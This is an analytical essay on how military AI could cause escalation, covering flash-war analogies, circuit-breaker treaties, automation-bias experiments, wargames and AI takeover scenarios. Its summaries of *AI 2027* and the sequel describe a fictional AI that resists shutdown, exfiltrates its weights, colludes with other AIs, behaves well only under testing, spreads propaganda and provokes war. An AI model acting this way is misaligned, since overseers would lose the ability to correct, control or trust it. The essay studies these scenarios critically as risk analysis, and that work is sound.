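Orders in an army normally pass through several ranks, which takes time and gives more people a chance to object. *AI and Autonomy in War*, from the American military research organisation CNA, argues that common fears about AI weapons overlook the larger process through which armed forces decide to use force. CNA judged the risks behind these fears to be low, but it measured risk by outcomes such as civilian deaths and attacks on friendly troops, which leaves open how an enemy government might react to a mistake. The ranks may not always be a safeguard, either.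 Scharre points out that armies have so many ranks because one commander cannot direct 10,000 soldiers, and a swarm of drones might not need them.

The comparison works best in cyberspace, where an attack travels as fast as a trade and the attacker can repeat it with almost no effort. Scharre says that Russian cyberattacks have disabled Ukrainian digital infrastructure in seconds and that a cyber conflict could unfold in minutes. He expects cyber attackers and defenders to hand control to machines much sooner than other forces will. The comparison works next best for drones fighting at close range, which may be only seconds from their targets, leaving a person no time to approve each reply. Scharre thinks this kind of fighting along an entire front might be 30 or 40 years away, mainly because armed forces are slow to change how they fight. Even then, a battle too fast for people to manage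 would become a larger war only if somebody widened it.

The comparison is weakest for nuclear launch. A trader who waits gets a worse price, but a country whose submarines can retaliate after an attack gains little by firing before the enemy's missiles land, and firing early risks responding to a false alarm. Most of the pressure to hurry comes from launch-on-warning policies and the fear of losing missiles in their silos. Governments created that pressure long before anyone proposed putting modern AI into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and they could reduce it without changing any software.

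The fast parts of a conflict can still affect the slow ones. A cyber exchange that lasts seconds could damage a warning network, and a government might then spend an hour deciding, wrongly, that a nuclear attack was coming. *Artificial Escalation* combines the two in this way, with a 24-second run that resembles a flash crash and a much slower 82 minutes before China's launch.

### Could armed forces have circuit breakers?

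The most ambitious proposal is in *Preventing a flash war*, a Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law paper by Kyle Brown, a US Army officer, and the academics Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton. It proposes an "escalation metric" based on factors such as growth in the number of combatants, the spread of fighting to new fronts and the variety of weapons in use. A treaty would require every military AI system to contain a circuit breaker tied to this metric. If fighting grew too quickly, the breakers would pause or scale back attacks on all sides, while surveillance systems kept running so commanders could see what was happening.

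Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a stock exchange can halt trading because it controls the market, and that nobody controls a battlefield. They also accept that a pause might favour an aggressor who has already taken what it wanted. They propose letting defenders respond proportionately and designing the metric to catch subtler aggression. They would accept some tactical defeats to prevent a larger war, which might be reasonable for an outside power but is a lot to ask of Taiwan.

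Their metric, which counts combatants and fronts, also looks too slow for the cases most like a flash crash. It would not have detected the 24-second run, in which no soldier moved. A faster metric based on alert levels or network traffic would be easier to trigger, either by mistake or deliberately by an enemy. Scharre's warning about predictable behaviour applies here, because an army that knows exactly when its opponent's weapons will pause can attack during the pause.

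Each side would also have to trust that the other's circuit breaker worked. Brown and colleagues cite the international body that polices the ban on chemical weapons as a precedent, but its inspectors can visit a factory and test what they find. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that checking a promise about software is very different from counting missile silos. A government that showed its rivals enough of its code to convince them might also show them how to defeat it, and it could change the code after the inspectors left. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) attributes the underlying problem to the lack of any authority above the combatants that could enforce a fail-safe.

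Even the stock market's circuit breakers limit crashes more than they prevent them. Scharre reports that they halted trading more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015. An army would not stay in an agreement that halted its weapons that often.

States have not come close to agreeing on a shared way to stop a flash war. According to the Global Challenges Foundation's *GCF Risk report 2026* (2025), a United Nations group has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017 without producing a binding agreement, and more than 50 states have endorsed a declaration on military AI, but it is voluntary. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, notes that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a strategy in January 2026 to speed up the Pentagon's use of AI.

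More modest safeguards need less trust between states. CNAS (2021) proposed that states share information about their AI systems and notify each other about them, so that a malfunction would look less like an attack. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* suggests technical talks on automated "firebreaks" in command systems, which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. A country could also install firebreaks in its own systems without waiting for others. Scharre similarly argues that a government that thinks automating a nuclear launch is unwise has reason to keep the decision in human hands, whatever its rivals do.

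In the model, a cap on just one side stops the spiral if it takes effect early enough. In *Artificial Escalation*, the cap would have had to cover changes in alert level, which the American system could make without approval.

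## Who is in control in these stories?

To prevent one of these disasters, a government has to know why the AI contributed to it. A drone that sinks a submarine may have faced a situation its training did not cover, or it may have done what its designers intended. The scenarios describe four ways AI causes harm, and each points to a different remedy.

| Picture | What goes wrong | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
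| Failing tool | The system meets conditions that its training did not cover | Better testing |
| Obeyed adviser | People accept bad advice that they could have rejected | Trained users |
| Bad interaction | Systems that work as designed push each other towards war | Agreements between states |
| Agent with its own aims | The system uses or provokes conflict to get what it wants | Alignment: making a system's aims match what its developers intend |

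### A tool outside its training

*Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) summarises three scenarios by the legal scholar Ashley Deeks in which a state's autonomous systems start a war by mistake. In one, underwater vehicles escalate a confrontation partly because an autonomous system can't interpret a warning shot. A ship's captain would probably take the shot as a last chance to turn back.

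For this to cause a war, the designers must have failed to plan for warning shots, the navy must have let the vehicle respond without human approval, and the other government must mistake the malfunction for an order. Drone A231 in *Artificial Escalation* fails in a similar way when its new orders take it too close to a submarine.

A navy could test for this by firing warning shots at the vehicle in exercises, but testers can only try situations they have thought of, and they can't test against an enemy's secret systems. The navy could also program its vehicles to withdraw from anything unfamiliar, though that would make them less useful. Deeks asks how much care a state must take to avoid legal responsibility for such a war, and the state's testing records would presumably be part of the answer.

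### An adviser that people obey

The war in *The Machine Beneath* happens because leaders accept their systems' advice three times in a row. The story therefore depends on how readily people defer to a machine, which researchers can measure.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested this on 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants had to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds. In each test round, part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to decide.

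In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The researchers varied at random whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst and whether it was correct. They also varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. How often they switched after advice from an AI depended on their background in AI. The researchers scored this background by combining familiarity (how much people had heard about AI), knowledge (two quiz questions) and experience (such as programming or using AI applications). The table gives the estimated chance of switching after AI advice, with other differences between people held constant.

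| Measure of AI background | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

So people who knew a little about AI followed its advice most, and those who knew a lot followed it least. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how well they understand a subject. If they are right, a short briefing on AI might make an officer more deferential to it than no briefing. But the experiment compared people who already differed in their knowledge of AI, rather than teaching them about it. Only 25 of them answered both quiz questions correctly, so the estimates for the most knowledgeable are uncertain.

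Participants also sometimes had good reason to switch, because they did little better on their own than by guessing. They got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would have scored 2.5. When the adviser was said to have been extensively tested, they switched more often for a human analyst than for an AI. They switched more often for the AI only when both were said to be still in testing. A mistaken human intelligence officer might therefore have misled the leaders in the collision stories just as easily.

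The later West Point experiment used the same task and measured mistakes more directly. Kahn and colleagues compared the 236 cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, the cadets followed wrong advice from an AI in 3.9 per cent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the comparison group.

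Both groups seemed much more likely to ignore good advice, doing so in about 45 per cent of trials, but this figure is probably inflated. Kahn and colleagues counted it as algorithm aversion whenever someone didn't switch answers after correct advice. The number of trials is about what one would expect if they included every easier round with AI advice, so many of the people who didn't switch may already have had the right answer.

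The cadets also paid more attention to how well the adviser had been tested. They switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when it had supposedly been tested extensively and 4.6 per cent when it hadn't, while testing made little difference to the young members of the public. West Point teaches its cadets about AI, which may explain the difference, but the cadets were also better at the task before they got any advice, and they took the survey three years after the public did.

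These results make automatic obedience look less likely than the collision stories assume, at least among trained people who can check the advice. A president who hears that missiles will land in 73 seconds has little time to check it, and in the nine-country experiment people switched more often in the harder rounds. The experiments also tested only individuals. Kahn and colleagues point out that a military's procedures could call for more trust in a system than it deserves, and training individual officers would not fix that.

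### Advice in the war room

Erskine and Miller argue that researchers and diplomats have focused on AI on the battlefield and neglected its influence on decisions about whether to go to war. They think governments will inevitably use it for these decisions soon, because other professions already rely on it and no state wants to fall behind its rivals. They worry that leaders will mistake fluent text for careful judgment and endorse recommendations they can't examine.

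Erskine and Miller also raise a problem that the collision stories leave out. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, many of them rivals, and each may build its own AI, so a president could receive conflicting recommendations during a crisis. They think this would make the advice even harder to understand. But it could also prevent blind obedience, because a president who receives opposite recommendations has to choose between them. In *The Machine Beneath*, American leaders receive advice from only one system.

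One contributor, Vold, is less pessimistic and argues that AI advice could help tired or emotional commanders by narrowing their options and helping them picture the consequences. A government that banned such advice to prevent automation bias would lose that help.

### Systems that work as designed

The 24-second run in *Artificial Escalation* is an example of the third picture. Each side could test its own software thoroughly without discovering what the two systems would do together.

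In this picture, escalation requires only systems that react to each other without anyone approving the responses. It can happen without a malfunction or a gullible leader. Blame is also hard to assign, since both governments may have been careful. The remedies are the same as those proposed against a flash war, mainly agreements between states, though a cap on one side's system can also help.

### The race in *AI 2027*

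*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known scenario about an AI with aims of its own. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Their story follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China, as they compete to build AI that can do AI research.

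People start the conflict between the two countries. In 2026 China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power and begins to gather its best researchers around DeepCent. Some Party members already suggest blockading or invading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's newest model. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. The spies copy about 4 per cent of the file from each of some 25 servers, in under two hours.

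The US President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in retaliation. These do little damage because China has cut its main AI site off from outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan. By August OpenBrain's models are doing most of its research, and officials fear that a six-month lead could leave the other side defenceless. The White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres. Chinese hawks urge action against Taiwan, which makes more than 80 per cent of American AI chips. China also asks about an arms control treaty, without success.

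Agent-4 arrives in September and is better at AI research than any human. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks and could reward honesty only where someone could check it. As a result, its goals are to keep advancing AI and gaining influence, and it treats its developers' rules as a nuisance. It plans to design a successor that shares its aims. An older model finds signs of this, and in October someone leaks the researchers' warning to the press. A committee of officials and company leaders must decide whether to stop using Agent-4, with DeepCent only two months behind.

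In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which wins officials over with good advice and skilful lobbying. China, frightened by its own researchers' warnings, offers major concessions in return for a pause, but the President refuses because America is winning. In 2029 the two heavily armed countries sign a peace agreement that is really a bargain between their AI systems. The following year, the AI created under that bargain kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

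In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes to slow down and brings in outside experts, who confirm that Agent-4 was trying to pass on its own aims. OpenBrain shuts it down and builds models that are easier to understand. The United States pools its companies' computing power to stay ahead of China, and countries eventually join a federal world government. This ending is only partly reassuring, since Rodriguez and Cox describe the scenario's two outcomes as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

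The United States and China do not go to war in either ending. Before the committee's vote, people order every hostile act between the two countries, from the theft to the cyberattacks. The rivalry matters because it gives the committee a reason to keep using an AI that its own researchers distrust.

### An AI that turns states against each other

An AI provokes conflict much more directly in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, AI Futures Project's sequel to its *AI 2027*. The main differences from the original are that OpenBrain has two strong American competitors and Agent-4 resists being shut down.

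Agent-4 expects its developers to discover that it has aims they didn't intend, so it looks for a way to escape. It helps run OpenBrain's cybersecurity and uses that position to let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. DeepCent's own AI, which also has unintended aims, secretly agrees to cooperate with Agent-4. The US government then shuts Agent-4 down at OpenBrain. DeepCent freezes its copy too, but by then Agent-4 has sent its weights to computers around the world.

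On 5 November Agent-4 publishes its weights online and contacts the leaders of several dozen countries. It tells them that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. The United States threatens sanctions on any government that uses Agent-4 and offers to divide 15 per cent of its AI computing power among those that accept inspections. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, refuse the inspections and start using Agent-4.

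Agent-4 then makes the world more dangerous to make itself more useful. It helps criminal groups so that governments will want its help in catching them, and it spreads anti-American stories through thousands of fake accounts. As war looks more likely, some governments put it in charge of targeting for drone swarms and cruise missiles. Elsewhere it hacks military software, though it never gets into any country's nuclear command systems. Agent-4 and its Chinese partner estimate their chance of taking over at only 10 per cent, and most of that chance depends on getting people to fight each other.

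On 4 December an Iranian drone swarm hits an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Russia and China warn that further AI development could justify a nuclear response. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure but goes no further, on the advice of Elara-3, an American AI that shares its developers' aims. Agent-4 and its partner decide that a world war is now unlikely and offer Elara-3 a deal in which they leave Earth alone in return for three-quarters of the rest of the universe.

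The least convincing part is how quickly governments trust Agent-4. Several give it control of weapons within a month of receiving an unsolicited message from it, even though Washington has declared it dangerous. Armies usually take years to adopt new software. Kokotajlo says the upheaval and the treaty that follows feel "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", though he adds that similar things often happen in the group's exercises. If leaders didn't already rely on its advice, Agent-4 could still hack military systems, but it would have a much harder time persuading them to start a war.

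According to AI Futures Project, the deal could just as plausibly have collapsed into a world war, and the author chose the peaceful ending largely because it was easier to work out.

### Futures with different assumptions

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), has five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI research speeds up dramatically once AI does the research, and whether one organisation or many control the most advanced systems. CFG acknowledges that these dimensions are imprecise, but they make it easy to see which assumptions an ending depends on.

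In "Plateau", progress slows because developers run out of good training data, and AI agents still struggle with long tasks. Real progress in 2026 has already been much faster. The scenario still has a dangerous ending, "Decentralised mayhem". A company releases a capable model whose weights anybody can download, and in December 2027 outsiders remove its safeguards. Criminals use it to attack businesses and local governments, and the major powers often ignore attacks on their rivals. After hackers compromise thousands of American servers, the authorities shut down the infected systems, which costs billions of dollars.

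No AI in that ending has aims of its own, and the model does what its users ask. That makes it a story about misuse, which fits none of the four pictures very well. Better alignment wouldn't be enough if people could remove it from a copy of the model on their own computers. The scenario's remedies are stronger cyber defences and a ban on publishing the most powerful models.

"Big AI", another of the five, has an ending called "Silicon blackmail", in which a few companies control AI so completely that even governments can't challenge them. Here too, the threat comes from people, though the AI systems work well.

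### How strong are the premises of a takeover?

A takeover like the one in *AI 2027* requires AI that quickly becomes better than people at AI research and has aims its developers didn't intend. It must also hide those aims well enough, or be useful enough, that people keep it running.

The dates have changed most. In July 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a year and a half to their median forecast for when an AI would outperform the best human programmers. In November 2025 they explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and that their median forecasts had been somewhat later. In December they corrected a mistaken curve on one of their graphs.

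A delay wouldn't weaken the argument much, however. AI Futures Project expects events to unfold in much the same way if they begin in 2030 or 2035. The speed of progress after AI takes over AI research matters more. *AI 2027* allows nine months to get from superhuman programming to an AI far better than people at everything, but says progress could plausibly be about five times slower or faster. If it took four years, researchers would have much longer to find out what goals Agent-4 had, and diplomats could negotiate a treaty.

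The assumption about aims is harder to test. *AI 2027* acknowledges that experts disagree about what goals advanced AI will have. Its account of Agent-4 is a detailed guess about what happens when training rewards results more reliably than honesty. The story also assumes that AI systems stop reasoning in readable text and start using long strings of numbers that people can't follow. *AI 2027* says the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic" if the systems kept reasoning in text that was readable and mostly honest.

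Erskine and Miller object that language models only imitate judgment and understanding, and that fear of future AI escaping control distracts from the dangers of existing AI, especially leaders handing it their responsibilities. Their warning about leaders is well founded, but a takeover might still be possible even if AI only imitates understanding. An AI that copies itself to other computers to avoid a shutdown is dangerous whether or not it understands what it is doing.

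Some readers of the sequel thought it overestimated people. One argued that the four hospital deaths that cause a political crisis in the story would be forgotten within days, and that the government wouldn't care about AI until it was too late. Kokotajlo admits that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" in the original's slowdown ending, when it would more likely have resisted.

### When the remedy doesn't fit

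As a remedy, the authors proposed in July 2026 that the United States and China jointly slow AI development and check each other's compliance, delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until around 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the extra time would go partly towards solving alignment. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the authors also want AI companies to disclose everything except their models' weights. Kokotajlo told Axios that a good plan was worth recommending even if the audience probably wouldn't listen.

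If an AI has aims of its own, remedies that work for other problems can fail. The West Point cadets sensibly gave more weight to advice from a well-tested system. But Agent-4 recognises when it is being tested and behaves well until the test is over, so an officer who did as the cadets did would trust it too much.

A treaty can fail in a similar way. In the sequel, the three AIs design the system that will enforce an arms control agreement, and they secretly build their bargain over the universe into it. Most of the governments that sign don't know about the bargain. Requiring human approval isn't enough to keep people in control either. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-5 still needs permission for major decisions in 2028, and officials almost always give it.

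## What do people do when they play out such a crisis?

In a wargame, people play states or commanders and work through a crisis. Wargames can test how people decide in groups, as governments do. The experiments on automation bias could not, because they tested people one at a time. The player acting as defence minister has to persuade the one acting as intelligence adviser, and an observer can note which arguments work.

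Games are a good way to find moves that nobody had thought of. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), the wargame designer Yuna Huh Wong recalls Thomas Schelling's remark that nobody, however intelligent, can list the things that have not occurred to them. An opponent in a game may do one of those things.

Games are a much poorer guide to how often something would happen, because the players know that nobody will die. Schelling thought players could come to treat a game as if it might be real. But War on the Rocks, in an article on a series of 394 games, warns that real policymakers may not behave as players do.

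For AI scenarios, it matters a great deal whether anyone in a game responds to the players' moves and how long the players have to decide. The written stories depend on rapid responses, but the main games with human players leave out most of the time pressure, and some leave out the responses too.

### The first deaths in RAND's game

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong and colleagues, describes a game in which China was the strongest power in East Asia and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance it. All sides had AI and autonomous systems. The designers wanted to know whether making decisions at machine speed would lead to equally fast escalation.

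Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation published an account of the moves. The United States began with a cyberattack meant to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central decision-support system. The attack achieved little because the carrier was too old-fashioned to depend on Laoshi. American and Japanese warships then held an exercise around the Senkaku Islands, with their missile defences set to fire without approval, and China only watched. Next, on its AI's instructions, China blockaded Japan with one destroyer outside one port. The American players didn't understand the purpose of the blockade, and it failed.

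China turned to unrestricted submarine operations. Its forces sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship and shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. Nobody had died yet. The United States and Japan decided that China had gone too far and sank a crewed submarine. China replied with a full-scale missile attack that damaged the two fleets and killed people. The fleets withdrew, China declared victory, and the game ended, though the American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

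Wong's team had speculated beforehand that robots might destroy each other without anybody caring. But she says the first human deaths "really raised the temperature". In the moves that led up to those deaths, China may have thought it was taking little risk because it was hitting only machines, while its opponents were losing patience. This inadvertent escalation helps to explain RAND's finding that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, since an attacker who thinks nobody will care about a drone has less reason not to attack it.

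RAND also concludes that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, but the foundation's account contains little evidence of this. The American and Japanese side decided to sink the submarine after a series of provocations. The AI's most visible contribution was its advice to mount the one-ship blockade, which confused everybody, and slower software could have given the same advice.

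The foundation passes on another explanation from RAND, that escalation is less likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, roughly as on the American and Japanese side, than when machines make the decisions and people are in the ships, as on China's. But the Americans and Japanese spent the game reacting to China and finished it by retreating, so an admiral could read the result as an argument for delegating more to machines. One game with one set of players is too little evidence to establish either lesson.

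To show resolve, players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems. A driver in a game of chicken does something similar by throwing the steering wheel out of the window, so that only the other driver can swerve. This is dangerous if the other driver doesn't notice, and in the wargame China made no visible response to the automatic missile defences.

### A defence system that fires by mistake

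The Hoover Institution at Stanford University has built a game around a machine that kills people by mistake. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, report what happened when 214 people with government, military, intelligence or academic backgrounds played it in 48 teams. (They also had language models play.)

The players advise the US President. Chinese militia boats are manoeuvring dangerously close to an American carrier group near Taiwan, and have shot at a helicopter without hitting anyone. The group's commander wants to switch on a new AI system that links the ships' defences. It can require human approval before firing, but according to the briefing, full autonomy makes it 25 to 30 per cent more effective. The President's priorities are to protect American lives, then the ships, and only then to avoid escalation.

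The researchers randomly assigned teams to hear that the system assessed threats correctly either 70 to 85 per cent or 95 to 99 per cent of the time, and to have either a well-trained crew or one with only basic training. Neither difference had a detectable effect on the orders the teams chose. That is surprising, because a system with 70 per cent accuracy gets three assessments in ten wrong, and the waters were crowded with small boats. The West Point cadets, by contrast, paid attention to how well an adviser had been tested.

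However, a sample of 48 teams could easily have missed a moderate effect. If 24 teams heard each version, and 12 in one group and 18 in the other gave a particular order, the difference would still fall short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

In the second half of the game, the President has turned on the system, regardless of what the players advised. After three days, an American destroyer opens fire and kills Chinese militiamen, whom the Chinese public treats as heroes. In one version, China then moves to take control of the sea and air around Taiwan. In the other, it denounces the Americans but calls for calm, and its boats pull back from the carrier group. The players did act differently in the two versions. They judged China by what it did after the accident, whereas the leaders in the collision stories mostly judge the other side by a program's predictions.

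Teams that chose something aggressive in the first half had a 94 per cent chance of choosing something aggressive in the second, against 65 per cent for teams that had first chosen something de-escalatory. Hawkish teams tended to stay hawkish, but the 65 per cent doesn't mean that two-thirds of the cautious teams went to war. Lamparth and colleagues count gathering foreign intelligence, "defend" and even "preserve status quo/deter" as aggressive, and they warn that the labels are subjective.

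In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, the journalist Joshua Keating (2026) describes playing a version of the game from the Chinese side. He played in autumn 2025 with political staffers and China specialists in Washington. His team had a system that was 95 per cent accurate in tests. After a tense discussion they switched it on, but required a person to give the final order to fire. Every other group made the same choice and kept to it as the crisis worsened. The system fired on an American ship anyway and killed some of the people on board.

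Players in this game gave the AI much less freedom to act than the governments in *Artificial Escalation* do. But the organisers had scripted the accident, so the game can't show how much safer those limits would have made them. The script also raises the possibility that a requirement for human approval could malfunction, because it is partly a software setting. Rebecca Hersman, a former Pentagon official, told Keating that meaningful human control means, at a minimum, that a system won't exceed the authority it has been given. A navy would have to test that separately from the system's ability to tell a fishing boat from a warship.

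### Would the other side forgive a machine?

After such an accident, a lot depends on how the injured government responds to the excuse that a machine did it. It might be more forgiving than if a human officer were responsible, since a malfunction reveals no hostile intent. It might also be less forgiving, because somebody chose to trust the machine and any government could use the same excuse to cover a deliberate attack.

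*Algorithms and Influence* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022) examined how AI affects decisions in a crisis. Lin-Greenberg also presented survey experiments with American national security practitioners in the Cato Institute's *Perceptions of AI and Crisis Decision Making*. The use of AI, whether by friendly forces or a rival's, significantly changed what the practitioners decided, so they did not treat a machine's action as equivalent to a person's. The research on strategists in the notes to *Artificial Escalation* points towards a harsher response to the machine's action.

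If that holds in a real crisis, a hotline call blaming the software might do little good and could make things worse. The finding would also weaken the case for telling rivals about military AI in advance, because learning that an attack was a malfunction would not much reassure a rival that is angrier about malfunctions than about human mistakes. A survey can't settle this, because its respondents don't have to answer for dead sailors or face a public demanding revenge.

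### Overconfidence and automatic launch

The largest of these games was about cyberattacks on NC3, the nuclear command network, but some players brought automation into it themselves. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran it with 580 players in 115 teams, in countries including Thailand, Norway, Argentina and the United States (*Hacking Nuclear Stability*, 2023). Each team acted as the cabinet of an invented nuclear power, Our State. In the first crisis, an equally strong neighbour stirs up an uprising in one of Our State's regions, seizes the region and threatens to defend it with nuclear weapons. In the second, the neighbour invades Our State and is considering a nuclear first strike.

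The researchers gave some teams an "exploit", a cyberweapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons. Some teams learned they had a "vulnerability", meaning the neighbour had the same kind of weapon against them. Other teams had both or neither. A common theory holds that the vulnerable teams should be the most dangerous, because a government that may soon lose the ability to launch has a reason to launch first.

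| What the team had | Nuclear alert in the first crisis | Nuclear use in the second crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

The results contradict the theory. No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis, and every team that used them in the second had the exploit. Only about eight teams did so, and the gap between 21 and 11 per cent could easily be luck. But about half the teams in the second crisis had no exploit, so chance is unlikely to explain why every team that used nuclear weapons had one. Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence was more dangerous than fear. Players who believed they could disable the enemy's weapons were more willing to try to destroy them.

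Vulnerable players often said that doubt held them back. One explained that the team had "thought NC3 might be compromised". This makes scenarios in which a hacked warning network leads straight to a launch somewhat less worrying. However, the players only learned from a briefing that the enemy *could* cut their links, and didn't face links failing one by one while missiles were in the air.

More worryingly, many vulnerable teams then handed launch authority to lower-level commanders or made the launch automatic, to make sure they could still retaliate. One team wrote of "dead hand orders", which would launch its weapons even if its leaders were dead. Another told lower commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons against either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on NC3. Under those orders, the accidental intrusion at 2:26 in *Artificial Escalation* could have led to a nuclear strike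 within minutes, before any submarine sank.

These teams seem to have had the opposite worry from the players in Keating's game. Players kept a person in charge of a machine when they feared it would hit the wrong target, but some removed the person when they feared they would be unable to fire at all. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* similarly argues that real nuclear powers are less likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways the more confident they are that they could retaliate after an attack. A government that wants its rival to keep people in control of nuclear launch therefore has a reason not to threaten the rival's ability to strike back.

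### Patience and phone calls

In the first of Schneider's crises, players mostly turned to diplomacy, sanctions and defensive preparations, even though the neighbour had already taken territory and mentioned nuclear weapons. In the second, after an invasion, 85 per cent of teams ordered air attacks and 81 per cent put nuclear forces on alert, but only 37 per cent invaded in return and 9 per cent used nuclear weapons. Most players stopped far short of where the written stories end. In *The Machine Beneath*, by contrast, the Chinese leaders approve a first strike 45 minutes after a collision at sea.

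The players also had time to deliberate. Schneider's teams had about three hours for the two crises, and the Hoover players were planning for the coming week. Neither game included a program warning that missiles would land in 73 seconds. The players' patience is a good reason to doubt that leaders would approve a first strike five minutes after a show of force. It is much weaker evidence of what leaders would do if a trusted system reported that an attack had begun. Researchers could test that quite easily by giving some teams such a warning and very little time to respond.

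Schneider's teams also could not start a spiral, because nobody played the neighbour and the second crisis began in the same way whatever a team had done in the first. In the model of two alert systems, this corresponds to measuring the size of a single reply. In RAND's game, both sides replied to each other, and the crisis escalated from a failed blockade to a missile attack on two fleets.

Seeking contact is also easier on a form than in a crisis. Schneider's teams could choose diplomacy without finding out whether anybody would answer. When China's one-ship blockade puzzled the American side in RAND's game, the foundation's account records no attempt to ask what it meant. This looks a lot like the silence in the written scenarios, although no hotline had broken down in the game.

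In another game, run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution, experts dealt with uncrewed aircraft and ships meeting in the South China Sea. They concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for such craft even if China refuses to, or agrees and then cheats, because the rules would still reduce the risk of accidents and of escalation driven by algorithms (Breaking Defense, 2024).

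Restraint can also be risky. In NSI's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), China backed down when a human team sent ships through its blockade of the Taiwan Strait, but invaded when it faced a more cautious AI team. Two runs of one game can't establish that boldness works, but they illustrate how avoiding every risk of accidental war may make deliberate war more attractive to an opponent.

### Futures in which AI helps

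In the games so far, AI is either a hazard or something to keep under control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* also raises the possibility that AI could make nuclear crises safer. On 10 April 2025 the institute brought more than 60 officials, technical experts and members of civil society groups to Washington to discuss four hypothetical futures. The futures differ in how far states have put AI into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) and whether they have agreed on rules for it.

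Two of the futures are fairly stable. In "AI Stability Zone", AI is deeply embedded in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). It combines satellite, radar and cyber data to detect threats sooner and with fewer false alarms, and it helps commanders compare their options. Only people can order a launch, and AI may not change nuclear target lists or recommend targets. The United States and China have led nearly all the other nuclear states into a joint declaration on these limits. In "Human-Controlled Stability", states have kept AI out of almost everything except support work such as maintenance and logistics, and nuclear forces still rely on old hardware.

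AI itself has the steadying effect only in the first of these. Fewer false alarms would help a leader with ten minutes to decide, but they wouldn't prevent every disaster in the stories. In *Artificial Escalation*, China's radar correctly detects the cruise missiles, and better analysis of its data wouldn't reveal what kind of warhead they carry.

Participants in the exercise discussed possible futures and did not play out a crisis. The organisers asked them not to "fight the scenario" and to work out which eight to ten events would have to happen before 2030 for each future to come about. The stable futures, like the stories of war, are therefore arguments whose steps a reader can check.

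In both stable futures, governments accept limits only after near misses, including cases in which AI produced false information or misinterpreted its inputs during tension over Ukraine and Taiwan. Near misses also happen in "Asymmetric Instability", where Russia, Pakistan and North Korea have rushed AI into their nuclear systems, but those three countries carry on as before.

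## Do AI models escalate when they play a state?

The war in *The Machine Beneath* depends on a program that recommends a first strike within an hour of a collision at sea. Real military software of that kind is mostly secret, but researchers have had ordinary language models play leaders and advisers and recorded their choices. The models use nuclear weapons in nearly every game in some of these tests and almost never in others. The same model can do both, so interpreting a test requires knowing its set-up as well as its result.

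### The first experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had one language model play all eight nations in an invented world. Each run covered 14 days. Every day, each nation could send messages and take up to three actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. A second model then described the consequences. Some runs began with an invasion or a cyberattack, others with no incident. The researchers graded the actions by severity and turned the grades into an escalation score.

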